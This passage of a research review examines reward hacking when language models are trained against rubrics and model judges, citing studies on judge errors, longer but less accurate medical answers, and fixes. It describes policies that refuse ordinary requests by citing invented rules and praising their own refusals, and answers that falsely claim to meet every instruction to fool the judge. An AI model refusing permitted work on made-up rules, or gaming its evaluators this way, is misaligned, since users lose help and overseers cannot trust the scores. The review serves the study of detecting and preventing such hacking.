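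The decline can be much steeper. In *Rubric Dropout*, another Scale AI team trained Qwen3-8B with the same weak judge and rubrics from the same collection, then tested it on prompts from other sources. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the score from the training judge rose to 72 percent, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 steps and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

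### Three kinds of judge error

To find out why the weak and strong judges gave false credit, Mahmoud and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the criterion, the training judge's explanation and the panel's three explanations. GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence that left out the subject matter, and a smaller model sorted these sentences into three main kinds.

One RubricHub criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood). The following answers are invented, and each could lead to a different kind of error.

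- **Partial satisfaction.** The answer explains that plasma increases more than red cells, but never mentions the resulting hemodilution. The judge accepts half of a two-part requirement. The same error occurs when a criterion asks for three symptoms and the answer gives two.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit.** The answer says that mild anemia is common in pregnancy because of normal changes in the blood. The judge knows what those changes are and credits the answer with an explanation it never gave.
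- **Imprecise matching.** The answer says that total blood volume rises during pregnancy. That is true and on the same topic, but it is a different claim from the one the criterion requires.

The judging prompt already required the judge to reject a criterion if any part was unmet, so the judge failed to follow a clear instruction when it credited partly met criteria. A more explicit warning might not help much. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements, as Viswanathan and colleagues tried to do with their checklists, would prevent this error, but it would do less to prevent imprecise matching, which can also happen with a single requirement.

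The strong judge made far fewer errors, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same. A better judge thus seems to make fewer errors of every kind without eliminating any one kind. This finding depends on GPT-5.4's explanation of why another model was wrong, and GPT-5.4 was also on the panel whose verdicts defined the errors.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also used the medical run with the strong judge to look for criteria missing from the rubric. They had the same panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

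On 432 prompts, a majority of the panel chose a winner both with the rubric and without it. On 304 of those, or 70 percent, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it. The training judge's mistakes cannot be the main cause of this reversal, because the panel gave both verdicts.

Without the rubric, the judges rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall score.

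| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the judges found more errors and more material with little relevance to the question.

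This test used no rubric, but the judges' instructions still included criteria. Judges had to score conciseness and relevance separately, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the long answers that the training produced, so a judge with different instructions might have reported a smaller decline. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions, and each of the three judges gave the trained model a lower overall score.

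The overall rating fell in all four runs, but by less with the strong judge. In medicine it fell 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. The strong judge therefore also reduced the damage that people would notice without a rubric, and removed most of it in science. But the science model trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6 percent of comparisons with its untrained version.

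RubricHub's rubrics are machine-generated, so they might simply be poor. To check, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, using rubrics that physicians had written and the policy had never trained on. On the 718 prompts with a majority winner under both methods, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model 68 percent of the time, while judges without them preferred the untrained model 57 percent of the time. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The reversal therefore also appears with physician-written rubrics, but it is much weaker.

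### The same reversal in later runs

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting once. They estimated how much the results depended on the choice of evaluation prompts, but not how much the results would vary between training runs.

Later experiments make it unlikely that the medical result was an accident. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same Qwen model on the same collection with a different judge. GPT-5.4, using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions for judging without a rubric, preferred the medical model to its untrained version on 3.1 percent of prompts. In science the figure was 38.6 percent, close to the original 37.6. The medical answers had grown to almost four times their original length. In one case the model answered a question about allergies and coughing, signed off as Qwen, then answered again under new headings, and repeated this several times.

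*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports three medical runs with a newer model, Qwen3-4B. The score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, used to assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long answer.

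The reversal did not occur in creative and practical writing. In the same study, two judges given no rubric overwhelmingly preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's.

### Criteria that reward adding material

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the answers got worse because the rubrics mostly reward including more content. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight. Absence criteria, which penalize faults such as false or fabricated statements, carried 8.6 percent, and the rest fit neither group.

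Some imbalance is hard to avoid, because a doctor can list the facts a good answer about warfarin should include but not the practically endless ways an answer could mislead someone. HealthBench deliberately includes penalties, yet it is still weighted 76.1 percent toward presence and 22.5 percent toward absence.

During the medical run with the strong judge, the panel saw large gains on presence criteria and a small loss on absence criteria.

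| Kind of criterion | Share of weight (percent) | Met before training (percent) | Met after training (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Includes a safety warning | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Avoids something prohibited | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
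| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |

Scores improved most on safety warnings, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without analyzing the case. They improved much less on specific facts, which require medical knowledge, even though these facts made up almost half of the weight.

This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the link more closely by following each prompt across eight checkpoints. Comparing different prompts would have been misleading because difficult prompts tend to produce answers that meet fewer criteria and contain more errors. Within the same prompt, answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The number of absence criteria met had almost no relation to length.

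These are still correlations between measures that all changed during training, so something else about the training could have made answers both longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second policy on rubrics with more absence criteria, which would have tested the cause directly.

Presence criteria were also unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). In this run, fuller answers contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Results were worse with the weak judge, GPT-4o mini. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*, had a language model extract and check the medical claims in answers to 300 HealthBench prompts. Over a run with that judge, the number of claims per answer rose from 15.8 to 38.4, and the share that was false or fabricated rose from 30.5 to 45.1 percent. The average answer therefore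 went from about 5 false claims to about 17, and from about 11 true claims to about 21.

### Tests of the explanation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the rubric reward changed. A harmless rewording changed the reward by about one point. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3 points and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, so neither edit made a clear difference.

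This supports the idea that rubrics reward added content and largely don't penalize faults. The incentive existed before training began, so training can't have caused it.

Giving absence criteria more weight did little to help, which suggests that the balance of weights was not the only problem. Ryu and colleagues had a language model increase those weights and trained a new medical policy. It won 8.5 percent of comparisons with the untrained model, up from 3.1 percent, and its answers were about as long as before. On HealthBench, the win rate fell slightly, from 7.1 to 6.3 percent. In the three-seed study, tripling the weight of critical criteria and penalizing needless tests produced a score of 25.3 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 under the original weights.

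These failures suggest that the weights are not the whole cause, but they are consistent with missing criteria. A larger weight only strengthens a penalty already in the rubric, so it can't help if no criterion mentions the fault. It also can't help if the judge fails to notice the fault.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the loss to adding up separate verdicts. As in the warfarin example, minor merits can make up for a missing warning, and a rubric with 26 criteria offers many more minor merits. When the researchers kept every criterion unchanged but had the judge give one score for the whole list, the score on the physicians' criteria ended at 36.7 instead of 26.0, recovering 38 percent of the loss. Requiring groups of related criteria to be met together recovered almost as much.

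The comparison doesn't fully isolate aggregation, though. Implicit aggregation may supply some of the missing criteria, because a judge that gives one overall score can mark an answer down for rambling even if no criterion mentions it. Most of the loss also remained. In science, neither change recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points the policy had lost. The sum and the missing criteria probably both contribute, and no experiment has cleanly separated their effects.

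Length alone is a poor explanation for the low scores, because training also changed what the medical policy included in its answers. A version with a lower length limit wrote answers that were 42 percent shorter, yet it scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

A developer training with a weak judge would like to stop when the real gains end. The training score can't show when that happens because it keeps rising, and using a panel of frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure called the self-internalization gap, which needs no judge.

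It relies on a model's ability to meet far more of the criteria when it sees them. The untrained Qwen model earned 24.6 percent of the panel's medical reward from the prompt alone, but 75.3 percent when the prompt also included the rubric. Training in these runs never brought the policy near that level without the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the current policy writes answers with the rubric $C$ in view. The method then compares how likely the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

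$$\Delta_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x, C)}\left[\frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right],$$

where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The gap is normally negative, since a model is more likely to write a rubric-guided answer when it can see the rubric. As the policy learns to write such answers unprompted, the gap rises toward zero.

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −0.4 with the rubric and −1.0 without it, a gap of −0.6. If later training raises the log-probability without the rubric to −0.7, the gap narrows to −0.3. If the gap then widens to −0.5, the policy has begun to move away from the answers it would write when given the rubric, and the developer should go back to the earlier checkpoint.

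Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. For the medical policies trained with the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the two peaked at the same step in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and 75 steps apart in the 32-billion-parameter model. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when choosing by the training judge's score.

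The benefit is modest, because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak. The exact match in timing also might not recur. In one set of results for the 7-billion-parameter model, the panel's reward was 37.89 percent at step 250 and 37.92 percent at step 350, so the peak could easily fall at a different step in another run.

A larger limitation is that the gap can reveal judge errors but not criteria missing from the rubric, because it only shows whether a policy is learning to write what the rubric rewards. In the runs with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until near the end of training, so it gave no reason to stop early. Yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained models to the resulting policies.

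Rezaei and colleagues turned the same idea into a training method. A frozen copy of the untrained model is given the rubric and acts as a teacher. The policy writes an answer without the rubric, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's, without a judge scoring the answer. On medical RubricHub prompts, the method raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 25.1 to 37.0 percent, compared with 35.5 percent for GRPO with GPT-4o mini as the judge. On HealthBench, GRPO scored 32.9 percent and the new method 30.1 percent.

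The distilled policy's answers were shorter, and 35.1 percent of their claims were false by the end of training, compared with 45.1 percent under GRPO. The rubrics can't explain this difference, because both methods used the same presence-heavy ones. A plausible reason is that the teacher limits the policy to answers the original model would write if asked to meet the criteria, while GRPO rewards any answer the judge credits, including those the original model would almost never write.

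### Model judges as the reference

Nearly all of these results depend on treating a stronger model's verdict as correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared their judges with medical and science experts, who had labeled about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores for "pass" and "fail" verdicts.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, the weak training judge | 76.3 | 74.5 |
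| GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The weak training judge agrees with experts less often than the panel does, which supports the main result on judge error. But the strong training judge agrees with experts about as often as the panel does. The panel rejects 15 to 28 percent of the strong judge's new credits, and the strong judge may be right in some of those cases. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound because they require all three panel judges to reject a criterion. That seems fair for the weak judge but less certain for the strong one.

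The experts labeled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, and they used different rubrics. In reward hacking, a policy learns to produce answers that look acceptable to a judge, so a panel that is reliable on ordinary answers may be less reliable on those.

The experts also checked only verdicts on individual criteria and weren't asked which complete answer they preferred, so the finding that answers got worse overall rests on models' judgments alone. The three panel members agreed on this finding in medicine, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a reason to doubt it in science. Its two judges compared a trained policy with the untrained model without seeing a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent decisions, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model 90.3 percent of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it 1.2 percent. The science prompts and policy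 differed from Mahmoud and colleagues', but when judges disagree this much, the choice of judge can decide whether a result counts as hacking.

The medical findings are better supported because both judges preferred the untrained model, and scores based on physicians' criteria also favored it, although a model applied those criteria. DeepSeek's preference was less consistent, averaging 65.7 percent with a standard deviation of 13.2 points across the three training runs, so a single run could have made the reversal look either slight or severe.

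### A holistic reward on the same prompts

Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics in all four of their main runs, so the runs show that explicit criteria can be gamed, but not whether a learned reward model would have been gamed sooner. A fair test would be to train two policies on the same prompts, one with a rubric and the other with a reward model, and have judges who saw neither reward compare the policies throughout training.

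Ryu and colleagues came closest to this. In one of their runs, the training judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model and gave a reward of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge assessed rubric coverage and whether the content was necessary and correct.

| Medical policy | Rubric criteria met (percent) | Preferred to the untrained model (percent) | Average length (characters) |
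|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Trained on the rubric score | 35.7 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Trained on an overall preference | 27.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |

Training with the holistic reward improved coverage much less than training with the explicit rubric, but GPT-5.4 usually preferred the resulting answers to the untrained model's. On these prompts, the explicit rubric was far easier to game than the holistic judgment.

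The comparison favored the holistic reward in one respect, because that reward trained the policy on much the same question used in the final test. A different model judged the test, so the policy is less likely to have merely learned the training judge's quirks. But the training judge was a prompted language model with 35 billion parameters that could read the rubric and reason about whether each part of an answer was needed. A reward model trained on people's comparisons might have favored longer answers too.

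## Training against judges that can be fooled

Ryu and colleagues got good results using the overall preference of a judge that could reason about an answer before scoring it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale tested how much such reasoning helps when a policy trains against the judge for a long time.

The researchers followed Gao's design. GPT-OSS-120B served as the gold judge and scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9. The researchers used these scores to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some judges to give a score immediately and others to write out the gold judge's reasoning first. They then trained the second group with GRPO, giving more reward the closer a judge's score was to the gold score. Each judge then supplied the only reward for policies with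 4 to 8 billion parameters, which trained for up to 1,200 GRPO steps.

Training against judges that answered immediately produced the pattern Gao had found. Most policies reached the top score of 9 from their training judge, while their scores from the gold judge peaked and then fell. A larger judge raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty at any of four strengths.

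With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

### Answers that impressed the gold judge

The researchers read more than 100 answers from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found the same strategy throughout. The policy declined ordinary requests, cited an invented rule that forbade them, and added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave high scores for obeying it. The judge's prompt already warned against answers crafted to win a high score, and several rewritten versions did not help.

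The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. In Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1 compares each answer to a creative-writing prompt with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on these prompts, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4, but only 39.1 percent on the benchmark's harder technical prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8 percent on the creative-writing prompts and 86.2 percent on the technical ones. Its answers included requirements that the user had never set, and GPT-4.1 tended to mark down the competing answer for missing them.

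Models trained against reasoning judges got far higher scores from the gold judge than models trained against non-reasoning judges. But a user who asked for an essay and got a refusal would have been better served by the untrained model. Both kinds of judge led to reward hacking. With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores did not reveal it, and the researchers found it only by reading the answers.

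### Similar agreement, opposite results

Before training any policies, the researchers measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, shown below on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores late in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers at once | 87.8 | fell |
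| 14B, answers at once, with rubrics | 89.7 | fell |
| 4B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | rose |
| 8B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | rose |
| 4B, reasons, but learned only from gold scores | 85.1 | fell |
| 8B, reasons, but learned only from gold scores | 86.0 | fell |

A judge's agreement was almost useless for predicting the results of training against it. The judge with the highest agreement led to hacking that the gold judge could detect, while one of the judges with the lowest agreement led to rising gold scores. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed in agreement by less than a point but had opposite effects.

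Only one of those two judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. A judge that copies this reasoning probably copies its mistakes too, so a policy that learns to fool that judge also fools the gold judge. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results better than the idea that reasoning makes a judge robust, because judges that reasoned without having seen the gold judge's reasoning failed in the usual way.

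The second row of the table is the most relevant to rule-based rewards. The gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a judge that answered immediately used it both while learning to score and while training policies. On the static test, rubrics raised the judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 before it had special training, but by only two points afterward. Policies still hacked the trained judge. Because this judge used implicit aggregation, the experiment doesn't show whether separate verdicts on each criterion would have been harder to hack.

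### Why a static test misses what training finds

A static test of a judge uses a fixed set of answers, usually from other models. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores only the policy's own answers, which change as the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on other models' outputs can therefore mislead. The Meta and Yale study took its 738 test answers from the same collection as the judges' training data, which predates the rules the policies invented.

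Average accuracy also hides rare errors. A judge that is right 98 percent of the time can still accept nearly every worthless answer of one particular kind. If the test includes no answers of that kind, the judge's score won't reflect the flaw, but a policy that happens to produce one can still exploit it.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* turns this into a prediction. The judges in that study compared a policy's answer to a math problem with the correct one, and the researchers examined 14 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. They defined a pattern's exposure as the number of rewarded answers it should produce in each training step:

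$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

A pattern's exposure is $N \cdot \hat p \cdot \text{FPR}$, where $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in these runs), $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose the judge accepts one pattern 90 percent of the time, but the policy writes it only once in a thousand answers. Its exposure is about 0.2. If the judge accepts a second pattern only 30 percent of the time, but it appears in 4 percent of answers, its exposure is about 3.1. The policy is likely to exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge accepts the first more often.

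In the main experiment, policies exploited a pattern in 12 runs. The first pattern to take over had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. Exposure also distinguished exploited from unexploited patterns with a score of 0.974, where 0.5 is guessing. The judge's static accuracy scored 0.379, worse than guessing, because a more accurate judge was sometimes easier to exploit. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was built from, which had 93.3 percent accuracy, in one.

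Every case of exploitation occurred on the hard problems because of how GRPO scales rewards. When most answers in a group fail, a fake answer that the judge accepts gets a large advantage, about 1.7 to 2.0 in these runs. On easy problems, where many honest answers also earn the reward, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

These results come from one small policy, and the researchers had to plant the patterns in its fine-tuning data. Without planting, the patterns were so rare that the policy exploited no flaws within 300 steps. The study is better evidence about which flaw a policy finds first than about how often hacking happens in ordinary training.

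A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set still matters, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones at the start provides little useful training signal. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, treats a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good training.

### Planted biases in a rubric judge

Real judges have many overlapping biases, so it is hard to tell when hacking began or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting one known bias at a time. They call their set-up CHERRL. One judge scores the answer against a rubric, a second checks for a chosen feature, and the reward is

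$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, usually 0.5. The feature was a set of favored words, a warm closing, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed three-part format. Because the researchers recorded both scores, they could see when the policy began to collect the bonus without improving its answers.

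They trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers passed set thresholds. Since any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common starting step. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings.

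| Prompts | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Onset (training step) | Range over thresholds | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Favored words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Favored words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 | 454 |
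| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 | 482 |

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" to mean how quickly a policy finds a bias. They relate it to an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The ratio compares the odds that a good answer has the feature that the bias rewards with the odds that a poor answer has it. If the feature appears in 10 percent of good answers and 20 percent of poor ones, the ratio is (10/90)/(20/80), or about 0.44. Policies found features with ratios near 1 within about 120 steps, but took more than 450 to find self-praise, which was more common in poor answers. A likely reason is that ordinary training makes good answers more common, along with whatever features they have. There were only six runs, though, and the ratio doesn't rank all of them correctly by speed of discovery.

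The policy found the bias toward warm closings faster than any other bias on medical questions, but never found it on instruction-following prompts, where warm closings are rare. The reverse happened with the bias toward the three-part format. The researchers think rarity explains both failures to find a bias. That would fit the exposure formula, since a judge's bias does no harm until the policy produces something that triggers it.

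The second property, exploitability, is how quickly the policy increases a behavior after finding it. Most features spread quickly, within 100 steps of onset, but the three-part format spread slowly. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the favored words every time, the warm closing 99 percent of the time and self-praise 95 percent, but the format only 66 percent. A larger bonus led to an earlier onset but did not make the format spread faster. Its frequency took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

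Self-praise, the bias that took longest to find, did the most damage. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with self-praise. On a test of instruction following, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. A short trial run could easily end before such a bias shows up.

### Finding the onset in training logs

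A developer with an ordinary judge sees only one score, so Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to look for hacking in the data a developer would have: the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores. They did not tell the agent which bias was present. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed a shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at different training steps, and narrowed down when it began.

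The better of two versions missed the reference onset by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual format run. General coding agents given the same logs missed it by averages of 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors, which looked at a few answers from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Giving them the scores didn't help. A warm closing looks harmless in any one answer, but a sharp rise in how often it appears during training is evidence of hacking.

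The agent cost about five cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it routinely. But all six logs contained hacking, so the test could not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Each run also had a single planted bias that added a constant bonus for a visible feature. Subtler hacking, such as confident but false medical claims, would be harder to see in the logs.

### Precise rules and persuadable judges

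A precise rule specifies what an answer should contain, but someone or something still has to decide whether a particular answer contains it. If the judge is a language model, the text it reads from the policy can include claims about the answer itself. A reply to the warfarin question might include a statement that it covers every serious risk, and a careless judge might credit it with the bleeding warning even if the warning is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that even their strong judge kept crediting unmet criteria throughout training.

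If a script counts words and the limit is 200, a 230-word answer fails, and describing the answer as brief doesn't change the count. The policy can still satisfy such a rule in an unhelpful way, for example by cutting the most useful sentence, but the fault there is a missing criterion rather than an error by the judge.

Scripts err differently, mostly by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested scripts that compare mathematical answers with known solutions. When a script accepted an answer, it was right more than 99 percent of the time. But the scripts rejected about 14 percent of correct answers on average, often because the format differed, such as 90° where the solution had 0.5π. These rejections slow learning but don't reward wrong answers.

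Huang and colleagues passed the answers that the script rejected to a language-model judge, to recover any that were correct. With an untrained 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the policy's average score on math benchmarks rose to 57.3 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for the script alone. They then trained the judge to recognize correct answers, which improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. But after about 450 steps with the trained judge, the policy had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single symbol or a long string of gibberish, and its best score was 55.6 percent.

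The script had correctly rejected those answers, but an answer needed to pass only one of the two checks, so the judge could still accept anything the script rejected. Meta's mixture of judges requires an answer to pass every check, so the script's rejections would have stood, including any rejections of correct answers.

Huang and colleagues also had success with a judge trained to give only a verdict. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the policy's accuracy showed no late collapse. They suggest that misleading text can more easily influence the verdict when a judge writes out its reasoning. This success seems to contradict the Meta and Yale results, where judges that answered immediately did badly, but the tasks were very different. Checking whether an answer matches a known solution leaves much less room for persuasion than rating an essay from 0 to 9. This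 is a reason to have judges assess narrow propositions, although neither study tested them in open-ended tasks.

Developers could also add a script to block each trick they discover. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, blocking a policy's first exploit delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, and then a different exploit took over. Blocking known tricks helps, but developers have to keep doing it throughout training.

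### Several judges with a shared bias

The Meta and Yale researchers suggest using several judges or prompts, among other defenses. If each judge makes different mistakes, an answer that fools one should fail with the others. The benefit depends on how different the mistakes really are. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges:

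$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

Four judges ($J = 4$) with independent errors count as four. If the average correlation between their errors is $\rho = 0.5$, they count as 1.6 independent judges, and adding more judges at that correlation cannot bring the total above two.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations between judges' errors of 0.94 to 0.97 for juries made up of one Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of one MiniMax model. Mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent when all the judges used the same prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. The judges in both studies evaluated fixed answers, so the results don't show what happens when training pushes a policy toward errors that the judges share.

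Disagreement among judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates self-praise by one point, their scores look the same as if self-praising answers were truly one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can distinguish these cases from the judges' scores alone, so a developer needs outside evidence of quality. They also summarize earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that combining reward models often reduces overoptimization but that policies can still exploit flaws all the models share.

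Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested several judges by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against them on grade-school math problems. The reward was the judge's log-probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the model judged its own solutions, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to more than 90, but in a longer run accuracy collapsed while the reward kept climbing. The solutions had become empty assertions that the answer must be right.

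The researchers then averaged the log-probabilities from four judges: the policy itself and frozen models from three other developers. Averaging logarithms gives considerable weight to a single judge that disagrees. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 99 percent and the fourth assigns it 1 percent, the reward is the same as if all four had assigned it 31 percent. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, as the policy found empty arguments that most of the judges accepted. All four judges were fairly small models, and stronger ones might have taken longer to fool.

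The tricks in the Meta and Yale study would also have been hard to catch by majority vote, because the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1 all favored the Llama policy's answers. These judges were hardly independent, since the training judge had learned from the gold judge, and OpenAI had made both the gold judge and GPT-4.1.

A small amount of outside evidence helped more than extra judges. Rentschler and Roberts returned to the policy that judged itself and included the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 10 percent of the problems. Accuracy then stayed stable in the long run, but it declined slightly when they did this for only 1 percent. This method is possible for grade-school math, but essays and medical conversations usually have no correct answer to supply.

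## Changing the rubric to reduce reward hacking

Developers without correct answers to supply can still change the rubric. Fixes proposed since 2025 include adding criteria against known tricks, writing new criteria as the policy changes, scoring a random part of the rubric at each step, giving credit for criteria only in groups, and attacking the rubric with bad answers before training. Each helped in its own tests, but researchers have rarely compared them with one another.

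### Criteria against known tricks

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow long, detailed instructions. A judge checked each answer against a rubric written for the prompt, and the answer received a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. In early runs, Maverick began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving undeserved credit.

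The researchers then added two criteria to every rubric. One requires an answer without artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires that the last sentence not be cut off. Because the reward is all-or-nothing, an answer that fails either criterion gets no reward, whereas it would lose only a small share under a weighted sum.

One test prompt asked for up to five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the extra criteria wrote five jokes and stopped. The policy trained without them followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, revised one joke, and then printed the whole set repeatedly. He et al. say the two criteria fully solved the problem, but they give only this example and don't report how often such answers appeared.

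They also fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from an F1 score of 0.515 to 0.728. To show the benefit, they print two party invitations that were supposed to contain only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge counted its exclamation marks in the text and rewrote the invitation several times. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge wrote one invitation without the counting or rewriting, but it used ten exclamation marks, an error that a short script could have caught.

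The main weakness of fixed criteria is that someone has to foresee a reward hack or notice it in the answers. For example, a ban on self-evaluation might have caught the self-praising refusals in the Meta and Yale study, but the policy could have dropped the praise and kept citing invented rules.

### New criteria during training

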